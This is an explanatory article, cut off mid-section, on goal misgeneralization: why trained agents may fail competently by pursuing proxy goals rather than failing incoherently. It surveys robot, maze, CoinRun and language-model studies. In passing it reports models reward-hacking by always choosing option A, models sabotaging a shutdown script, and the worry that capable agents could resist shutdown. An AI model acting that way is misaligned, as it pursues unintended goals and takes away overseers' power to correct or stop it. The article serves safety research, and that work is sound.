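# Making learned agents fail incoherently rather than competently outside their training distribution

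## What happens when a trained agent leaves familiar conditions

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired through training rather than one a programmer wrote. Household robots, game-playing programs and language models that operate other software can all be learned agents. Developers can check how such an agent behaves in the conditions they trained it in, but not in every condition it will meet afterwards.

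An agent that fails in unfamiliar conditions may lose its skill and fumble, stall or act more or less at random, or it may keep its skill and use it to bring about something nobody wanted. AI safety researchers mostly consider the second kind of failure more dangerous. This raises the question of whether agents can be designed to lose their skill in unfamiliar conditions before they use it to cause unwanted outcomes.

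### A coffee robot and a vase

Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), a research agenda written at UC Berkeley, gives an example of how the problem starts. A robot learns to make coffee on a worktop that holds only mugs and ingredients. It then goes to work in a real kitchen, where the worktop also holds a vase.

The robot's *policy* is the learned rule that turns its observations into its next movement. One common way to produce a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries things and receives a number, called the *reward*, that is higher when the result is better. The training procedure then adjusts the policy to make high rewards more likely. The *training distribution* is the range of situations in training and how often each one occurs. Here it consists of bare worktops, with the mugs in various places. *Distribution shift* is a difference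 between the conditions a system trained in and those it now faces, such as the presence of the vase. Researchers call a situation unlike those in the training data *out-of-distribution*, or OOD.

Suppose the quickest reach to the kettle passes through the vase. As Plaut points out, breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three. Let *c* be 1 if the robot makes coffee and 0 otherwise, let *b* be the number of vases it breaks, and write what the owner cares about as *R* = *c* + *wb*. For an owner who treasures the vase, *w* is a large negative number. For an indifferent owner it is zero, and for an owner who wants the vase gone it is positive. In training the worktop is bare, so *b* is always 0 and *R* = *c* whatever the value of *w*. All three owners would therefore give identical rewards, and the owner's preference about the vase cannot be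 inferred from them. More training on bare worktops would not help, because *b* would still be 0 in every case.

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to achieve, such as making coffee without breaking anything. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training, such as making coffee regardless of what stands in the way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how often the two goals require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses two ratios for this, where α is the share of training situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy and β is the share after training. The bad combination is α close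 to zero and β close to one. For the coffee robot, α is exactly zero, and β depends on how many kitchens have something fragile within reach.

Saying that a robot "has" a proxy goal is shorthand for its behaviour fitting one. Plaut warns that nobody can directly observe an agent's internal goal, and that the concept may not even make sense. He still sees a real difference between an agent that tries to be safe and fails and one that never tries.

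The example is artificial in assuming that the robot has learned only from making coffee. Many current robots run on models that were first trained on large collections of images and text. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, note that such models give robots a broader understanding of what a scene contains. The training data for such a robot probably include many examples of vases and plenty of evidence that people dislike breaking them, but that evidence may not affect how the arm moves.

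Recent results suggest that robots often finish a task without doing it safely. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) gave the objects in simulated homes a health score that falls when a robot strikes, overheats or soaks them, and counted finished tasks separately from tasks finished without damage. A policy that had learned from human demonstrations to wipe a countertop finished every time, but safely only 35% of the time. GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from the chipmaker Nvidia, turned on a stove in 88% of runs and did so safely in 8%. It opened a microwave door in 92% and did so safely in 4%. Balaji and colleagues did not set out to test distribution shift, so their figures do not show how unfamiliar objects affect a robot, but they do show that the number of finished tasks is a poor measure of damage. When the team subtracted a penalty for damage from the reward,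 supplying the *w* in the notation above, a policy that learned to place a plate finished safely in over 80% of runs, compared with almost none when trained on the task reward alone.

### Losing skill and misusing it

Learned agents often lose skill step by step. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in robots that learn by copying demonstrations, most of which record successful runs in confined settings. If the gripper closes slightly off-centre, the policy's next movement is a poor guess, because the demonstrators rarely made that mistake and the data contain little about how to correct it. That movement takes the arm somewhere even less familiar, and the errors compound until the robot cannot recover.

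Performance can fall steeply. In a real-world test in *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025), a robot running the widely used model π0 picked and placed a vegetable in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 11 of 30 when distractor objects were present. Distractors don't always cause such a drop, since the paper's proposed policy went only from 30 successes to 29.

A success rate does not show *how* a robot failed, and the failures in a newer study are less reassuring. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) asked several robot models to pick up a named object in simulated rooms. Success fell by more than half between scenes with no distractors near the target and scenes with five or more. In a sample of 200 scenes whose failures they examined, almost all of the drop came from the arm going for the wrong object. They describe the dominant failure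 as "not generic instability" and think the likely cause is the training data that all the models shared, in which fewer than a fifth of the sampled episodes had four or more objects near the target.

A robot that goes for the wrong object has not necessarily acquired a new goal. Guru and colleagues attribute the error to weak perception, and a robot that mistakes a bowl for a mug may be pursuing the intended goal as well as its perception allows. But much of its ability to reach and grasp can survive even when it chooses the wrong object, which counts against the natural assumption that a robot in unfamiliar surroundings will simply stop working.

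In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills under distribution shift but acts as if pursuing a proxy goal. In their best-known example, an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and kept doing so after the experimenters moved the coin. They observe that most earlier work had looked at agents that fail to do anything sensible in new conditions.

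In a *competent failure*, the agent skilfully brings about an outcome nobody intended. In an *incoherent failure*, its actions serve no consistent goal. The coffee robot may knock the vase to the floor in either kind of failure. It fails competently if it smoothly sweeps the vase aside and delivers an excellent cup of coffee, and incoherently if its arm jerks about over the worktop and it makes no coffee.

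### Two axes of robustness

Engineers usually treat robustness as one quantity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), for instance, calls for an agent to perform comparably when a software tool times out, data arrive in a different format or a user rewords a request. By that standard, more robustness is better, and a robot that fails to make coffee and a robot that breaks the vase while making it both fall short.

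*2-D Robustness*, a short note from 2019, proposed splitting robustness in two. The note grew out of work on the report *Risks from Learned Optimization* and is about mesa-optimisers, which are learned systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, but the split also applies to learned agents in general. One axis is capability, or how well the agent's skills hold up as conditions change, and the other is alignment, or how well its goal continues to match the intended one. For an owner who wants the vase whole, the four combinations look like this.

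| | Behaviour still fits the intended goal | Behaviour has shifted to a proxy goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill holds up** | Success: the robot reaches round the vase and makes coffee | Competent failure: the robot makes coffee by the shortest route, through the vase |
| **Skill collapses** | Incoherent failure: the robot fumbles, makes no coffee and may hit the vase by accident | Incoherent failure: the robot fumbles in much the same way, and the proxy goal goes unachieved too |

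The two cells in the bottom row, where the agent is not competent, are hard to tell apart from outside because a goal shows only in behaviour competent enough to advance it. In the top row, the agent is competent and the outcome depends on its goal, so more capability robustness is good only when alignment robustness goes with it. *2-D Robustness* therefore suggests that, for some systems, we might prefer total confusion in new situations to competence in pursuing the wrong objective, mainly because a sufficiently capable agent might resist attempts to shut it down.

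The note links its two failures to a distinction that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew in 2018 between *benign* and *malign* failures. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly in a situation it cannot handle; it may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. Christiano accepted that benign failures, like human incompetence, could be catastrophic when the stakes are high enough. Unlike benign failures, malign ones push systematically towards whatever the system happens to favour.

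Christiano also saw that the distinction between incompetent and competent failure can blur. A system might predict what a person wants and then search every available plan for the one that scores best on that prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search will tend to find plans that exploit the error. A small lapse of skill in one component then makes the whole system fail competently, so incompetence may not be the safe option.

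Ordinary robustness has an obvious measure, the difference between performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, but *2-D Robustness* acknowledges that its two axes had none. In the comments, one reader suggested using the agent's behaviour in new conditions to infer the reward function it appears to be maximising, then training a fresh system on that reward and counting how many training steps it needs to do equally well. A large number would indicate that the original agent had kept a good deal of skill.

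Other readers doubted that an agent's skill can be cleanly separated from its goal. A robot that drops every cup could be described as skilled at dropping cups, and any clumsy behaviour can be redescribed in the same way. The best reply in that discussion is that observers normally have more evidence than the behaviour alone. They can retrain the system a little, or instruct it differently, and see whether the missing skill returns. Some cases are also clear from how the system was built. For example, a robot might plan by searching for actions that score well on a reward function its programmers wrote by hand. If it does badly in a new room because the search has become too hard, its goal is still in the code and only its skill has failed.

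### The design question

As conditions move further from those in training, the agent's skill drops, at some distance *S*, below the level needed to cause serious harm on purpose. At some distance *G*, its behaviour starts to fit a proxy instead of the intended goal. If *G* is smaller than *S*, competent failures can occur at distances between the two. If *S* is smaller, the agent can no longer pursue a goal effectively by the time its goal changes. The design question is whether *S* can be made smaller than *G* without reducing the agent's performance in familiar conditions.

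Two more familiar aims would make the question unnecessary if either were fully achievable. One is to cover every condition in training, so that distribution shift never happens. Plaut argues that a general environment contains too many possible situations, and that the world keeps changing, so an agent may meet something that did not exist when its training ended. Adding vases to the coffee robot's training data would prepare it for vases but not for the next unfamiliar object. He grants that broader training is likely to help, but he argues that it cannot remove the problem.

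The other aim is to accept distribution shift and make the agent generalise correctly every time. Plaut argues against this with the vase example, in which several goals fit the training data equally well, so the data cannot determine which one is right. This argument correctly rules out a guarantee, but an agent could still guess well. A robot whose underlying model has learned a lot about how people treat their belongings may well guess correctly about vases, though it has less to go on when the owner's wishes are unusual.

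Plaut also considers having a human or an AI supervise the agent constantly. Human supervision becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, and people may react too slowly to stop a harmful movement. An AI supervisor may also misgeneralise. He concludes that agents should recognise unfamiliar situations for themselves and then act cautiously, for example by asking for help.

Making skill fail first has the advantage of requiring less information than correct generalisation. A robot that loses its ability to act when a strange object appears does not need the value of *w*. The difficulty is ensuring that skill does fail first. For the coffee robot, *G* may be as near as the first vase, which would leave most of the camera image unchanged. *S* would have to be nearer still, but not so near that the robot stops working whenever someone buys a new mug.

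## Agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

Two research groups have proposed definitions of goal misgeneralization that distinguish it from ordinary breakdown. The definitions are mostly the same, but they differ on whether the agent must have been able to behave as intended.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues set two conditions for goal misgeneralization. In the new environment, the agent earns little of the reward it was trained on, and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of a mechanism with no goal. The second condition relies on a distinction from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) between describing a system as a *device*, by stating its output for each input, and describing it as an *agent*, by stating what it optimises.

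Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the record of what the system did and encountered in one run. The test compares two probabilities:

*p*(τ as agent) = Σ *P*(τ | *R*) *P*(*R*), summed over candidate rewards *R*

*p*(τ as device) = Σ *P*(τ | *d*) *P*(*d*), summed over fixed rules *d*

The agent probability is the average, over candidate rewards *R*, of how likely a system pursuing *R* would be to produce τ, with each reward weighted by how plausible it seemed beforehand. A common choice makes the likelihood for each *R* proportional to exp(*R*(τ)), so each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Such a system makes mistakes, but rarely ones that lose a lot of reward. The device probability is the same kind of average over fixed rules *d*, based on how likely each rule is to produce τ when run in the environment. An agent that earns little reward has undergone goal misgeneralization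 if, on average over its trajectories, the agent probability exceeds the device probability.

Langosco and colleagues checked the test on a small grid, where each candidate reward was for reaching a specific square. The middle columns below give the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour on the grid | As agent | As device | Probability that it is an agent |
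|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after its own starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies only the policy that gets stuck as a device. It is hard to run beyond toy grids. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is difficult and that the calculations soon become intractable. In their video-game experiments, they settled for finding a plausible proxy goal that would explain what the agent did.

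In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. They count a system as capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, where "a little" is relative to learning the task from scratch. This definition, which they call provisional, resembles the retraining test that a reader of *2-D Robustness* suggested.

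The extra condition matters for cases like the robots that reached for the wrong object when distractors were present. A robot that smoothly fetches a bowl instead of a mug could meet the first definition, but if it cannot tell bowls from mugs, Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability. Their definition is more useful for finding out whether the goal needs repair. The first, looser definition seems better for assessing danger, because a robot that skilfully does the wrong thing can cause harm whether or not it could have done the right one.

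Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that failed incoherently in one test and competently in another. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully round the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. This scored far below zero, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the competent failure was clearly worse in this environment.

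### Coins, mazes and keys

Langosco and colleagues built their experiments from Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels so that agents cannot succeed by memorising them. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The coin always lay against the right-hand wall during training, but in the test it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin.

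An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the experimenters estimated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that estimate implied, which suggests the coin had some influence on it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a different baseline, a program that only moves or jumps to the right. That program got the coin in 55.50% of levels and the trained agent in 59.13%. They think the small difference may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also describe a level in which the agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

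In one maze experiment, an agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept heading for that corner after the cheese was moved. When the experimenters varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. In another maze experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in random positions and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way.

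In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that the agents' apparent preference for colour depended on how they had learned to detect it. A digital image stores separate red, green and blue values, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent can therefore learn to detect a yellow line through either channel, and which one it learns to use is arbitrary. When the alternative to the yellow gem was a green line, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although their training had differed only in its random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most kept their skill, and a trained agent typically needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one moving at random. Testing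 a single trained agent may therefore reveal little about the goal that the same procedure would produce next time.

A proxy that never matched the reward perfectly can also mislead an agent. In the keys-and-chests game, the agent picks up keys and uses them up to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

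Like many reinforcement learning systems, the CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chooses movements, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and so guides the actor's training. The two apparently learned different proxy goals. The critic learned to value reaching the wall at the end of the level, while the actor learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference, and the estimates were highest at the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got that far. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have predicted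 the wrong behaviour.

Goal-directed behaviour outside training also appears beyond these few hand-picked cases. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents, each to seek one object or two different objects in turn. They then placed the agents in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs. Training did not determine which object an agent should choose, so its choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to fit a score to every object for each agent, assuming that the agent would prefer the higher-scoring object. These scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the reverse of what the yellow gem had suggested, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second.

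These tests are limited evidence of how common competent failure is, because in nearly all of them the experimenters moved or replaced the thing the agent was supposed to seek and left alone the things its skill depended on, such as walls, monsters and controls. A skill is likely to survive that kind of change. When the sphere-following agent's view was turned upside down, its skill failed. Whether the skill or the goal fails first depends on what changes, and it is harder to say whether skills outlast goals in general.

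### Whether behaviour divides into skill and goal

Both definitions assume that an observer can separate a system's goal from how well the system pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing behaviour alone is not enough to separate the two. They were studying machines that infer human preferences by watching people, but the argument applies to anything that follows a policy.

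They describe a system by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the system's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), which is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

Suppose the coffee robot sweeps the vase aside and makes excellent coffee. The natural reading is that it is skilled and indifferent to vases. Its behaviour fits at least three other readings just as well:

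- It has no goal, and its planner would produce the same movements for any reward.
- It is perfectly rational, and its reward is 1 for each movement it actually makes and 0 for any other.
- It is perfectly irrational. Its reward is −1 for each movement it actually makes and 0 for any other, and its planner always picks the worst option.

If the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back, the policy stays the same. A robot that is good at making coffee therefore behaves identically to one that is trying to avoid making coffee and is extremely bad at avoiding it.

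Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these readings, however contrived they seem. Their measure of complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any planner and reward that together yield π must contain enough information to produce π, so they cannot be much simpler than π itself. Each of the three odd readings needs only π and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the minimum length. Reversing two signs also adds almost no code. A realistic account of a person's aims and biases would be longer, so to choose it the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

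One reply is to run experiments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an observer who can choose the right environments can determine an agent's reward as fully as possible, assuming the agent behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this result does not extend to an agent of unknown skill, and they already assume in their own proof that the observer knows the complete policy. More tests therefore help only when combined with some assumption about the agent's competence.

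Such an assumption is fairly easy to defend for trained agents. The test that Langosco and colleagues use includes one, since its exp(*R*(τ)) likelihood treats the system as rational apart from some noise, and its list of candidate rewards leaves out contrived ones. Training had selected the CoinRun agent for getting coins, and it got them reliably while they stayed in their usual place. Someone who said that it was trying to avoid coins and failing would have to explain why training had produced such an agent. There is also reason to doubt the impossibility argument as a practical objection, because a similar argument would apply to physics. Physicists can shift complexity between the laws of nature and the starting conditions, but they still separate the two usefully.

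Besides retraining an agent a little, developers can examine the network itself. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, using mazes written out as text. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still reached the exit in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. It is hard to tell from this behaviour whether the model had a weak goal of collecting keys or had misjudged what the task required. The researchers also used *probes*, small programs trained to read particular information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze with the positions of the model and the exit, and the model's moves were broadly consistent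 with that map. Such a map can show that a wrong turn came from a mistaken picture of the maze, which is evidence about the model's skill, but it is weaker evidence about the model's goal.

### Language models

The earliest demonstration in a language model needed no further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the value of each unknown in an expression and then computes the answer. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When the expression had none, as in 6 + 2, Gopher still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. It could still do the arithmetic, but it had learned from the examples to always ask something before answering.

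*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a closer counterpart to CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of them, always putting the correct answer at option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by simply choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 26% to 94%.

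Because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, Mishra and colleagues could check whether the mathematical skill had survived. They counted the questions on which the reasoning reached the correct number but the model chose the wrong option. For Qwen2.5-3B, this happened on 19% of questions according to a program that compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, and on 66% according to a second language model acting as judge. The two methods disagree too much for either figure to be a precise measure of surviving skill, but both figures are well above the 0% and 6% that the same methods gave for models trained with the answers shuffled.

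In some models, the habit of choosing option A spread well beyond mathematics. One test prompt offered a choice between a harmful course of action and honest work. After the biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. Although this was only one prompt, the swap shows that the model was choosing by position rather than preferring harm. The two largest Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly avoided the shortcut, but size did not protect every family, since the Llama model that collapsed has 8 billion. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers restored some models, while others still chose A too often, especially on subjects outside mathematics.

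Whether always choosing A counts as a goal is debatable. The result fits Shah and colleagues' definition, because the models could often solve the problems. Under the agent-and-device test, though, "output A" is about as simple as a device can be, so the device explanation might well be the better one. Running right in CoinRun, by contrast, at least requires the agent to deal with obstacles.

A model can also appear to have lost a skill it still has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an example in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the question is labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses when it is labeled "Distribution: B", while "Bob" does the reverse. At first the model adopted each character about half the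 time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a weighted mixture of policies. Reinforcement learning increases the weight of whichever policy earns the most reward in training, and they prove that in an idealised version the weights of all inferior policies shrink towards zero. Alice earns more than Bob on label A, so the model ends up following Alice's policy. This includes her refusals under label B, which training never penalises because it contains no questions with that label. The model still contains the knowledge needed to answer those questions but no longer expresses it. They do not expect natural failures to look much like this one,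 but it shows that when a model stops performing in unfamiliar conditions, developers cannot assume it has lost the underlying skill.

### Repairing the goal

Most attempts to deal with goal misgeneralization try to make the agent learn the intended goal without changing its skills. The simplest approach is to vary the training more. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Shah and colleagues saw a similar effect in a game where an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer episodes they kept gathering shields after destroying every monster. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were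 gone.

In both cases the designers knew which variation was missing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a way to find missing variation automatically. A policy's *regret* in a situation is how much less reward it earns there than the best possible policy would. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed range of situations. *Minimax regret* training adds an adversary that searches for situations where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent then trains on those. If a mouse heads for the corner wherever the cheese is, its regret is high whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary will keep moving the cheese away from the corner.

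Two theorems support the idea. Rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the policy is within ε of the best possible score. As before, α is the share of training situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. A policy that always pursues the proxy can lose reward only in those situations, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, ordinary training may accept that policy. For example, with α at 1% and ε at 2%, a mouse that always goes to the corner would be good enough for training to stop. If 90% of situations after training distinguish the goals and the mouse loses more than half the possible reward in each, its average loss is more than 0.45.

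The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum will also be within ε of the best possible reward after training, however the situations are distributed. In the simplest case, where the agent can see everything about its situation, some policy is optimal everywhere and has zero regret. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε for the worst choice of situations, and so for any it meets later. The guarantee covers only situations that the adversary could have chosen.

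In practice the adversary is imperfect. The experiments used three grid games: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization in the corner and keys games until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the two goals, and in the dish game until about 1% did. In the corner game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at 1%, and some of the methods worked at lower shares. The strongest adversary could also edit existing levels and was given the exact best score for each level. It prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

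That exact score is rarely available outside toy games. When the adversary had to estimate it from the agent's own best attempts, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. High scores are hard to reach by chance where chests are scarce, so the adversary underestimated how much the agent was missing. The method also assumes that designers can create the distinguishing situations and that the reward in them is right. For the coffee robot, this means simulating kitchens with vases and already knowing the value of *w*. Where no such situations are available before deployment, the paper points to methods in which the agent asks an expert, which other researchers have tried in CoinRun.

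Armstrong and colleagues' method, *concept extrapolation*, is meant to work without rewards from the new environment. It identifies ways that the features an agent learned in training might extend to that environment. In CoinRun, the agent first trained as usual, with the coin always on the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and saved the first 50 steps of images from each. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

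An agent that maximised the average of the two candidate rewards got the coin in 65.42% of levels. Alternatively, a person could choose between the candidates by looking at one typical image for each, which supplies one bit of information. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. In some levels it turned back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind.

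This is a real improvement from very little human input, though the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked, owns ACE, and *CoinRun* does not describe ACE's inner workings, so other researchers cannot easily tell why it found the right pair of candidates or whether it would do so among dozens of plausible ones. The agent also had to spend time in the new environment before its goal was corrected. That does no harm in a video game, but a coffee robot exploring a real kitchen with the wrong goal might break the vase before anyone could answer its question.

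## What incoherent failure is and how it is measured

In an incoherent failure, an agent's actions serve no consistent goal. But researchers use "incoherent" for several kinds of behaviour, and the best-known measure captures only one of them.

### Four kinds of behaviour

An agent outside its training distribution may act at random, without regard to the effects of its actions. It may also respond differently each time it meets the same situation, lose its skill, or halt. The first three can occur separately or together. A coffee-making robot shows all three if its arm jerks about in a new way every morning and it never makes coffee.

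Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. A robot that picks its movements at random but starts from the same seed each morning will repeat the same useless motions every day. By contrast, a good rock-paper-scissors player is inconsistent in order to win, varying their moves from game to game because opponents can beat a predictable player.

A failure of skill can also be consistent. If someone knocks the coffee robot's camera out of alignment, the robot may pour the water beside the cup every morning.

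Language models can be inconsistent without losing skill. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 175 questions, 20 times each. Another model then sorted each set of answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. One of the tested models, Wolf, was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further trained on innocuous facts that together match Hitler's biography. When asked who it was, Wolf often claimed to be the chancellor of Germany, but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who *they* were. It still solved 95% of the problems in a standard school mathematics test, compared with 94% for the original GPT-4.1.

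Graham and colleagues point out that a model's answers may vary between runs because the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options, rather than because the model is incoherent. They cite an experiment in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down in the middle of a task. Most of this resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. They therefore chose short, clear questions that were high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 incompatible positions per question. A model that had learned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4, but its mathematics score had also fallen to 78%, so some of its inconsistency may have come from lost skill.

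Halting differs from all of these. A robot that cuts power to its motors whenever it sees a vase behaves consistently and may still have all its skills, much as the "Alice" model that refused to answer still had the knowledge it needed. Graham and colleagues count consistent refusal as coherent, so a model that declined all 175 questions would get a perfect score.

Inconsistency between runs can also hide competent failures. Suppose the coffee robot has a different goal each morning. On Monday it sweeps the vase aside to reach the kettle, and on Tuesday it empties the fridge onto the floor to reach the milk. Its actions across the two days serve no consistent goal, but it failed competently on both.

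### The hot mess theory of intelligence

Much of the interest in measuring incoherence comes from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher. He was responding to the fear that a superintelligent AI would relentlessly pursue a slightly wrong goal. He argued that this fear rests on the assumption that a more intelligent system will also be more coherent, yet humans are intelligent and constantly undermine their own plans. He instead proposed the *hot mess theory of intelligence*, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

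He tested the idea with 14 volunteers who had research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities: animals and other organisms, well-known people, institutions and machine learning models. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well each entity's behaviour fits a single, self-consistent set of goals. None of them knew the hypothesis. Within each of three categories (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

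This is weak evidence about AI, as Sohl-Dickstein largely accepts. He calls the survey a pilot and notes that the raters agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. People may also find it harder to tell what a clever animal is trying to do. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions.

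Even if the theory is right, a less coherent agent could be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while the fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective. Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the copy of his post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objected that an agent does not need to be very coherent to harm much weaker agents. Sohl-Dickstein says one advantage of incoherence is that developers would see it at every stage of development, whereas a coherent agent with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the difference mattered.

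### Error-incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein later worked with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, to replace people's impressions with a measurement. They run a model many times on the same task and divide its average error into two parts. *Bias* is the part that comes from a consistent mistake, and *variance* is the part that comes from differences between runs. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

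error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

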